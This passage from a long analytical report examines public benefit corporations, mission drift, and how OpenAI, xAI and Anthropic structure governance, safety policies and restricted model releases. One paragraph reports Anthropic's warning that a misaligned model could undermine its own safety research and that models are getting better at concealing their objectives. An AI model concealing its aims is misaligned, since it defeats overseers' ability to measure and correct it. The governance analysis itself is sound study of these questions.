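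A developer can therefore raise money as a public benefit corporation, and its first investors may sincerely share its aims. But those investors' own backers can change their priorities, either by choice or because a state legislature makes them, and later shareholders need not care about the mission.

### How listed PBCs protect their purpose

The danger increases when a PBC goes public, because anyone can then buy its shares. Suppose a PBC spends $20 million a year on its mission and has $80 million of profit left, and investors value it at ten times its profit, or $800 million. A buyer could pay $900 million, end the spending and own a company worth $1 billion. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift" in ordinary companies, and Dammann considers PBCs that sacrifice substantial profits obvious targets for such takeovers.

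A charter can make this harder. It can require a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the votes, to change the stated benefit or give up PBC status. It can also create dual-class shares, which give the founders extra votes so they keep control after selling most of the company.

Dammann read the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded on US stock markets by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company. Only four required a supermajority to abandon the purpose, and nine had dual-class shares. Eight had neither protection. None made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit, for example by offering to pay their legal costs.

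Most of the law firms involved had helped take only one PBC public, and PBCs that used more experienced firms tended to have stronger protections. Dammann therefore suspects that weak protections stem from inexperience, expects charters to improve and advises lawmakers not to tighten the rules yet. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the companies that left their purpose unprotected had lawyers who knew how to write a protective clause. Of those 15 companies, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, according to Dammann's summary of the work.

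Dual-class shares protect a company's mission from outside shareholders only while the founders believe in it. If the founders lose interest or need money, the same shares prevent anyone else from holding them to their promise.

The shoe company Allbirds is an example of how quickly a PBC can lose its purpose. It sold wool trainers, advertised its environmental aims and was once among the best-known PBCs. Dorff and colleagues quote its chief executive calling PBC status a "win-win for shareholders and for the environment". By 2026 the business had collapsed. Wahba (2026) reports in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that Allbirds agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, about 1% of the company's peak value in 2021, and announced that it would rent out computing power for AI. Its share price rose by about 600% on the afternoon of the announcement.

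Allbirds also asked shareholders to remove the environmental purpose from its charter. Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 26,898,660 votes in favour and 28,038 against, or about 960 to one. A supermajority clause would not have changed the result. The company then dropped its PBC status and renamed itself Smartbird, according to Asianet Newsable. Allbirds abandoned its mission because the business had failed, so the case is poor evidence that commercial success causes mission drift. It does suggest that shareholders who have lost nearly everything will not keep a social purpose for its own sake.

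### Survival and social results

If balancing profit against public benefit made companies uncompetitive, PBCs should fail more often than other companies. Staples and Sharma (2026) tested this in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, using California's version of the PBC, the benefit corporation. They compared 99 benefit corporations founded in 2012 and 2013, the first two years California allowed them, with 138 randomly chosen ordinary companies from the same years. By 2025, 18.2% of the benefit corporations were still active, compared with 24.6% of the ordinary companies.

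That difference could easily be due to chance. The survival rate for benefit corporations could plausibly be anywhere from 16.9 percentage points lower than for ordinary companies to 4.0 points higher. Staples and Sharma conclude that the legal form doesn't determine survival, but their sample is too small to rule out a serious disadvantage. Among companies that failed, the median benefit corporation lasted 987 days and the median ordinary company 1,031, a difference that could also be due to chance.

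Staples and Sharma counted a company as surviving if the state still listed it as active, but a company can stay listed for years while ignoring its purpose. They also left out companies that had merged or converted to another legal form, some of which may have given up their purpose in the process.

Very few studies measure whether companies do less harm or more good after becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). Dammann compared listed PBCs' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings with those of similar ordinary companies and found no statistically significant difference. There were so few PBCs that the comparison could have missed a moderate improvement. ESG ratings also depend partly on what companies disclose and would not reflect a small chance of a disaster.

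There is more research on B Corps, which are companies certified by the non-profit B Lab for meeting its standards and paying a fee. A PBC only has to file the right charter, though 16 of Dammann's 19 listed PBCs had also obtained certification for themselves or a subsidiary. B Lab reports that B Corps adopt a broader range of environmental practices, and that those with more practices tend to do better at reducing emissions and energy use. But B Lab is evaluating its own scheme, and companies that were already careful are more likely to apply, so the results can't be assumed to hold for PBCs that haven't been assessed.

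Researchers in Italy, which has a similar legal form, worry about the opposite case, in which companies treat the status mainly as a marketing tool. *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (2025) calls this "benefit washing" and suggests that vague impact reports are a warning sign. A company that reports poorly may still keep its promise, but without good reports outsiders have little chance of telling whether it has.

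### How a mission drifts

Commercial aims can also gradually displace a company's stated social purpose without a vote or any decision to abandon it. This is called mission drift, and it can happen through the way a company raises money, pays and replaces people, and sets targets.

Investors who expect the most profit from a company usually offer the highest price for its shares. A company that keeps raising money therefore tends to acquire owners who care more about growth than its founders did. Venture funds also have to return money to their backers, typically within about ten years, which pushes a company towards a sale or a stock market listing whether or not that suits the mission.

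Paying executives in shares also gives them a financial reason to overlook risks to outsiders. An executive with $50 million of shares gains $2.5 million if a product launch lifts the price by 5%, and loses nothing if the launch also adds a small risk for outsiders. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another isn't, strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest. Revenue is much easier to measure than disasters avoided, so it is hard to correct the imbalance by rewarding safety. A company could pay fixed salaries instead, but it might then lose staff to rivals that offer shares.

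Turnover can change a company even if nobody changes their mind. The employees who object most to a new direction are the most likely to resign, and a growing company replaces them with managers who have run large businesses. After a few years, most of the staff may never have worked there when the mission was the top priority.

Growth targets change which customers a company serves. Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people who can't borrow from banks, are the standard example. If each loan costs $20 to arrange, the lender needs 20% interest to cover that cost on a $100 loan but only 2% on a $1,000 loan. A manager who has to double the amount lent can do it much more cheaply by making larger loans to richer people than by finding twice as many poor borrowers.

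### Evidence from lenders and hospitals

Researchers can look for this kind of drift by measuring average loan size. In *Financial Performance and Outreach*, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007) studied 124 microfinance lenders in 49 countries. Among lenders to individuals, the larger and older ones tended to serve better-off customers. The pattern was weaker among lenders to groups whose members vouch for one another. This fits mission drift, but the study compared different lenders at about the same time, and the larger ones might have served richer customers from the start.

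Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, followed lenders over 11 years and found that average loan size had not increased across the industry and that lenders had not shifted towards cities or away from group loans. Commercial growth had therefore not displaced the mission in general. But lenders whose costs or average profit rose tended to make larger loans. Mersland and Strøm recommend that lenders focus on efficiency, since a lender with low costs can afford to keep making small loans.

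Average loan size is an imperfect measure of mission drift. Borrowers who repay a first loan often qualify for a bigger one, so the average can rise because poor customers are doing well. A lender can also drift while keeping its loans small, by charging high interest on them. The Mexican lender Compartamos began as a charity and listed its shares in 2007, when its borrowers, mostly poor women, were paying close to 100% interest a year, including tax. Its rates were already high before the listing, so it is not clear that new shareholders caused them.

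Hospitals provide a more direct test, because many US non-profit hospitals have become for-profit businesses. In *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more. Their death rates did not worsen relative to the other hospitals, and they did not treat a smaller share of poor or minority patients. State officials often attach conditions to such conversions, which may have helped protect patients.

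Gupta, Howell and colleagues estimate in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that when private equity firms, which had stronger financial incentives than the previous owners, bought US nursing homes, the death rate among short-stay patients rose by about 10%. Most of these homes were already businesses, so they had no charitable mission to lose. The result is still relevant to mission drift because it suggests that a change of owner can affect safety even when the buildings, patients' needs and regulations stay the same.

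The two healthcare results are compatible. A hospital's patients, doctors and regulators can notice some kinds of decline quickly, and a new owner who maintains standards may still find savings elsewhere. Drift seems more likely where owners want a fast return and customers struggle to judge what they are getting, as they certainly do with catastrophic risk.

### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and listed its shares in 2015. By 2017 its shares had fallen well below their first-day price and an activist hedge fund was demanding changes. That May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and over the following weeks the company cut about a fifth of its staff. B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification. At the time, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of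 the shares to approve the conversion, a threshold it has since lowered to a simple majority. Etsy did not hold a vote and announced in November that it would let the certification lapse.

Several of the mechanisms were at work at Etsy, where new shareholders wanted growth and a new chief executive arrived to deliver it. But Etsy continued its social efforts after losing the certificate. In 2019, when its sales were growing quickly, it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' deliveries. The company had given up an outside check on its conduct, but it is harder to say whether its conduct got worse.

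In June 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone cast more than 99% of their votes in favor of making it an *entreprise à mission*, France's rough equivalent of a public benefit corporation. The chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. Danone's shares then did worse than those of Nestlé and Unilever. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, complained about Danone's results and objected to Faber being both chief executive and chairman. The board removed him in March 2021, but Danone remained an *entreprise à mission*.

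Danone kept its new status, and shareholders might have wanted a different chief executive whatever its mission. Still, their June 2020 vote for a social purpose was a poor guide to how much profit they would give up, because it cost them nothing at the time and they lost patience when the company fell behind its competitors. Other chief executives might reasonably conclude that the law would protect a decision to forgo profit but would not protect them from being dismissed for it.

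The clothing company Patagonia avoided this problem by not having outside shareholders. It became a California benefit corporation in January 2012, as soon as the law allowed, and its founder's family still owned it when annual sales had grown to about $1 billion. In 2022 the family transferred the voting shares to a trust set up to protect the company's purpose and gave the rest to an environmental non-profit. Patagonia kept its mission as it grew, but a company that needs billions of dollars for computing power could hardly raise that much without outside shareholders.

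### Harms larger than the company

None of these studies measures how a company behaves when the harm it could cause exceeds its own value. Chen and Mezzanotti's data include Anthropic but record investment, not harm. The other companies sell things like shoes, insurance and small loans, and for most of them keeping the mission means somewhat higher costs. Allbirds could keep selling shoes while making them from wool, but a frontier developer that took its balancing duty seriously might have to withhold its most valuable product. No published study shows how a PBC's directors or shareholders respond to a sacrifice of that size.

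Owners of an AI developer may also have less time to correct mission drift. A microfinance lender drifts towards richer customers over years, so its owners can notice the change and reverse it. An AI developer that had drifted only slightly could still make one release decision that leads to a catastrophe. Shareholders could then sue the directors for failing to balance profit against other interests, but their shares might already be worthless if the damage exceeded everything the company owned.

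## What AI developers' charters, safety policies and filings commit them to

Some frontier developers have promised more than Delaware's balancing duty requires. OpenAI has given a foundation special powers over the company, and Anthropic has given such powers to a trust. The leading developers have also published policies to apply stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. How far these promises restrain a developer depends on who can enforce them and how easily the company can rewrite them.

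### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders said they wanted to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders who would lose money if it held a model back. But donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit, which controlled the subsidiary. A cap reduces the temptation to risk a catastrophe for an enormous profit, but one of these investors who put in $10 million could still earn up to $1 billion.

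OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many of them hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not have kept the company together without him.

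In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and abolished the caps on profit. The non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, attached conditions to the change. One requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Another lets a committee of the Foundation halt a release, even if OpenAI's own safety policy would allow it.

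These conditions are stricter than ordinary PBC law. In the earlier example, a PBC could earn an extra $100 million by selling a model to everyone, at an expected cost of $1 billion to outsiders. Most PBCs' directors could weigh the $100 million against the harm, but OpenAI's directors could not consider the extra earnings. They could still decide that open sale served the mission, for example because defenders needed the model. When the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on the Foundation's board and the company's, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board.

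OpenAI has also changed the mission statement in its tax returns. In its return for 2023, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make money. In its return for 2024, it said only that it would ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Critics noticed the removal of "safely", but the end of the profit caps is better evidence of drift, because it increased what investors could gain from taking risks. OpenAI had already used the shorter wording in its 2018 charter, and the attorneys general's conditions cover safety in much more detail than the mission statement did.

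### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. The company had given up the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of abandoning its public mission. xAI had not announced the change, which CNBC reported from state records more than a year later.

Musk controlled xAI, so he did not have to persuade sceptical shareholders to drop its social purpose, and nobody could have made him pursue it with any enthusiasm. SpaceX, another company he controls, bought xAI in February 2026. It would be hard to show that the legal change made xAI more reckless, since the company was little more than a year old at the time and had few products to compare. But the case suggests that a developer can lose its benefit status without customers or the public noticing.

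### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded in 2021. It has reworded its stated public benefit once, according to the charter documents quoted in Willison (2026). The first version committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that purpose with humanity's "long term benefit". The newer wording fits catastrophic risk better, but neither wording specifies how much profit directors should give up.

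The company's unusual protections are in its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
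| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. They choose four of its seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. They may be well placed to resist investor pressure, but they would have to rely on others' technical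 advice in a dispute over whether a model was dangerous.

The founders' Class F share protects Anthropic against the takeovers that Hart and Zingales worried about. A bidder could buy every share on the stock market and still have only 49.9% of the general votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders keep this control even after selling or giving away almost all their ordinary shares. Their control ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

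The founders also have the most power to remove the trust. NPR reports that dissolving it requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a powerful model. But any one founder could block the dissolution by refusing consent.

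Anthropic's founders and employees would lose a lot of money if its share price fell. Each founder holds more than $20 billion of shares, so a delay that cut the price by 5% would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so about $200 million of that loss would be their own. The pledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a founder who plans to spend the money on good causes has an altruistic reason to protect the share price too. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each on average if that total excludes the founders.

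Outside shareholders will find it difficult to defend the trust. A holder of $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance the interests they must consider. But Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. If those shares were worth $1 trillion in total, the investors would need $100 billion worth. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic can enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold. Members of the public, whom the arrangement is meant to protect, have no comparable right.

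### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A charter determines who decides what to do about a dangerous model, and a safety policy sets out how they should decide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all describe capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One such level might be the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. All three companies have also written down what they may do if a rival reaches that level without similar safeguards.

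| Policy | When the developer may do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It confirms that a rival has developed or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google, February 2025 | Other relevant organizations don't adopt similar protections | Nothing specified in the clause |
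| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It argues that its models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models | Get the board and the trust to approve the risk report |

All of these clauses contain the replacement argument. Google's version is the loosest, since its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that, once a rival had gone ahead, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI comes closest to the outcome standard, because it has to consider total risk, not just its own share.

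Small increases in risk can still add up. Suppose one careless developer's model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. A second developer removes its safeguards and raises the chance to 1.2%, because its model reaches some extra attackers and succeeds at some tasks where the first one fails. The second developer might call that increase small, but if the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, it adds $2 billion a year in expected harm. If five developers each add 0.2 percentage points, the total chance doubles to 2%, although each can truthfully say that most of the risk came from others.

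OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective than the other AI developer" sets a minimum that depends on how protective the rival is. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a rival released a dangerous model at level 2, OpenAI could in principle drop from 9 to 3, as long as it judged that total risk would not meaningfully rise. Another developer with the same clause could then drop to 4. The two could give up most of their protection while each remained more careful than the company it was responding to.

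### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a more limited promise, which separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also added public safety goals, regular reports on the risk from its models, and outside review of some reports.

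The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. Sharma reports that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve a risk report that relies heavily on the danger other companies' systems already pose. This sensibly gives trustees without shares a veto over the replacement argument, but the veto works only if staff recognize that their case rests on that argument and say so.

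*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on the policy, treats the revision as a failure of self-restraint. It compares the old policy to the mast Ulysses was tied to so he could not follow the Sirens' song, and argues that Anthropic untied itself. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one while it was raising tens of billions of dollars and its rivals were advancing quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

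Anthropic has a reasonable argument for continuing to train models while competitors race ahead. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. If leakage were complete, with competitors fully offsetting any pause, Anthropic would lose influence and revenue without making the world safer. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the same reasoning from the document Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, which calls the company's work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival.

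Anthropic's answer is more persuasive for a model that others can already match than for one that nobody else has. Attackers who can get the same help elsewhere lose little when Anthropic refuses them. But training a more capable model than any rival's can create a new danger and prompt rivals to try to match it. Anthropic's new promise to delay is meant for this situation and fits the head-start argument, but it depends on a developer believing it is ahead. When two companies' best models are close, each can honestly conclude that the other may be leading, and neither has to wait.

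The clauses may also affect rivals' expectations. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, traders who expected others to trade more traded more themselves. A developer that reads its competitors' policies now knows that they may relax their safeguards if it relaxes its own. This could deter a developer from doing so if it wants the whole industry to stay careful, but it also gives all developers a reason to expect that restraint won't last.

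Outsiders could tell drift from good judgement by watching how developers use the clauses. A company that wanted only to avoid pointless sacrifice would publish its evidence that a rival's model was equally dangerous, relax only the safeguards that had become useless, and restore them if the rival improved. California's Senate Bill 53 helps the public somewhat by requiring a large developer to explain any material change to its published framework within 30 days, but it doesn't stop the developer from weakening the framework.

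### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety might reduce its revenue. Its staff test each model before release for skills that could help cyberattackers, and Sharma notes that the results may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but saying it "may" delay a model doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so. The warning mainly protects the company from shareholders who might later complain about a delay, and it gives outsiders no right to demand one.

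Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its own 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding.

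The prospectus is also a poor guide to whether Anthropic meets the counting standard, under which it would include outsiders' expected losses in its decisions. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic lists catastrophes, job losses and rogue AI agents as financial risks to itself but doesn't estimate the losses to everyone else. The filing covers what securities law requires, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic ignores those losses. Chakravorti proposes covering them in a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic could include this in the reports that PBCs must already write, but he finds that its disclosures so far describe its efforts and not the results.

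Some of the warnings in Anthropic's filing concern its ability to know how dangerous its models are. The company told investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work. Nolan reports that Anthropic also said models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A company in this position could want to price or limit its risk and still underestimate it.

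Mowshowitz finds two further limits on Anthropic's restraint in the filing. First, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but it will slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too. Second, its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), and it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. Mowshowitz concludes that the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The lawyers who draft such filings might have softened the language whatever the founders believed.

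Anthropic could afford a short delay. According to Mowshowitz, it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, and its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion. If postponing a model for 90 days cost it a whole quarter's growth of that size, it would lose about $5 billion, or 4% of its cash. The share sale raised another $81 billion, and according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), nearly all the shares came from the company rather than existing owners. A pause lasting years would be harder to afford because Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Sharma suggests that boards ask for such a calculation before approving a launch, so that a delay doesn't turn into a financial crisis.

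When the shares began trading on November 19, Amodei promised more than the filing had. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This promise is much stronger than the one in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but nobody outside the company can enforce it.

Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because lawful uses could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. This is good evidence that the company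 will sometimes give up revenue to restrict how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence that it would slow down, since it continued to develop and sell new models throughout the dispute.

### Proposals for joint limits

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they would prefer a slower race. Altman told an audience in November 2026 that the rivalry was a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and that more caution was warranted. An agreement is the obvious solution if each would slow down provided the other did.

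In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project sharing its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, such a promise could reduce risk by making it less bad to lose. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and it has never publicly declared that Anthropic or Google meets these conditions.

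The newest proposals use a measurement that several companies could share. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training:

perplexity = *e*^loss

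Here the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer would not go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

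Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as safety improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal doesn't bind anyone yet, including OpenAI, because developers would first have to agree on the limits and on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

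In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could manipulate it, and it would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. This is the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems. Reinforcement learning doesn't change pretraining loss, so a developer could stop pretraining at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far better at hacking.

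A small error in measuring loss could also hide a large difference in training compute. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss fell roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so using ten times as much computing power lowers loss by only 11%. A developer that made its loss look 2% higher, perhaps by choosing an unfavourable test text, could therefore use about 50% more computing power without appearing to cross the limit. The exact numbers have probably changed since 2020, but an inspector would still need to check the test closely.

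Anthropic has published its loss record, which rivals can compare with their own, but it hasn't committed to stopping at any point. Its firmest voluntary step is its plan, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to give independent evaluators from several organizations access like that of its internal risk staff so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic also expects its figures for the pace of development to shift if the industry coordinates, which suggests that it would choose a different speed if its rivals slowed down too.

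Amodei wants legislation to supplement voluntary commitments. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposed principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Congress could impose these measures on developers that would never adopt them voluntarily. Until it does, Amodei's essay commits only Anthropic, and only to the parts the company has said it will carry out on its own.

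### The White House accord

Companies have agreed to more definite steps under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

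The accord covers SpaceX, and therefore xAI, which no longer has a public benefit in its charter. An auditor could also make other promises more believable, as outside inspectors do in Besley and Ghatak's theory. But a company that hires and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, unless somebody else approves the choice. The steps due by the end of January concern how companies supervise themselves. They don't require any company to charge for risk, sell less or keep a model from dangerous customers.

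A voluntary accord may still influence companies. Those that want government contracts or permission to build data centres have a reason to please the White House, and none of the six will want to be the only one without an auditor. That influence depends on the president's priorities and could disappear as quickly as the federal DNA screening rules did in 2025.

### Competition law

A court might also treat a joint limit on AI as an illegal agreement to restrict output, the danger Felstead saw in a joint pause. Developers would presumably defend the limit on safety grounds, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that an association could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself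 was harmful. A judge might distinguish a limit on catastrophic risk from a ban on price competition, particularly if developers remained free to compete on price and on every product below the limit, but companies could not be sure of that.

AI developers can reduce the antitrust risk of coordinating in several ways. Competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Congress has also made exceptions to competition law. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Defense Production Act allowed medical suppliers to coordinate under government supervision.

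Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, tries to avoid an agreement by having each developer adopt the limits individually. A company that slows down by itself isn't conspiring with anyone, although a court could suspect collusion if rivals exchanged public signals and then all slowed down at once. But each developer would have no assurance that the others will follow. OpenAI would have to keep to its limit even if Google passed it, which is the kind of sacrifice both companies' safety policies allow them to avoid.

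## How AI developers have priced, rationed and restricted their models

Developers have restricted several models without waiting for a joint agreement. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a weaker version because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Seven years later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes it as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. OpenAI and Google then launched models to small groups too. The table shows the main releases of 2026, with launch prices in dollars per million input and output tokens:

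| Model | Price | Who could use it | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | $25/$125 | About 50 selected organizations | Safeguards for general release weren't ready |
| Claude Fable 5, June | $10/$50 | Everyone, with filters on hacking, biology, chemistry and copying of the model | The filters were now strong enough |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | $10/$50 | Existing Mythos users, without the hacking filters | It could help defenders secure critical software |
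| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5/$30 | About 20 government-approved customers, with filters on hacking and biology | The US government asked for a limited preview |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | $2/$10 | A small group working mainly on cyber defence | Google wanted to be sure the model was robust |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | $8/$40 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | The same abilities could do good or harm |

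### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic launched its best model with 12 partners, counting itself. They included Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

In the April announcement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less dangerous model. Between April and June, it gave access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. The roughly 200 organizations with access were at most about one in a thousand of them.

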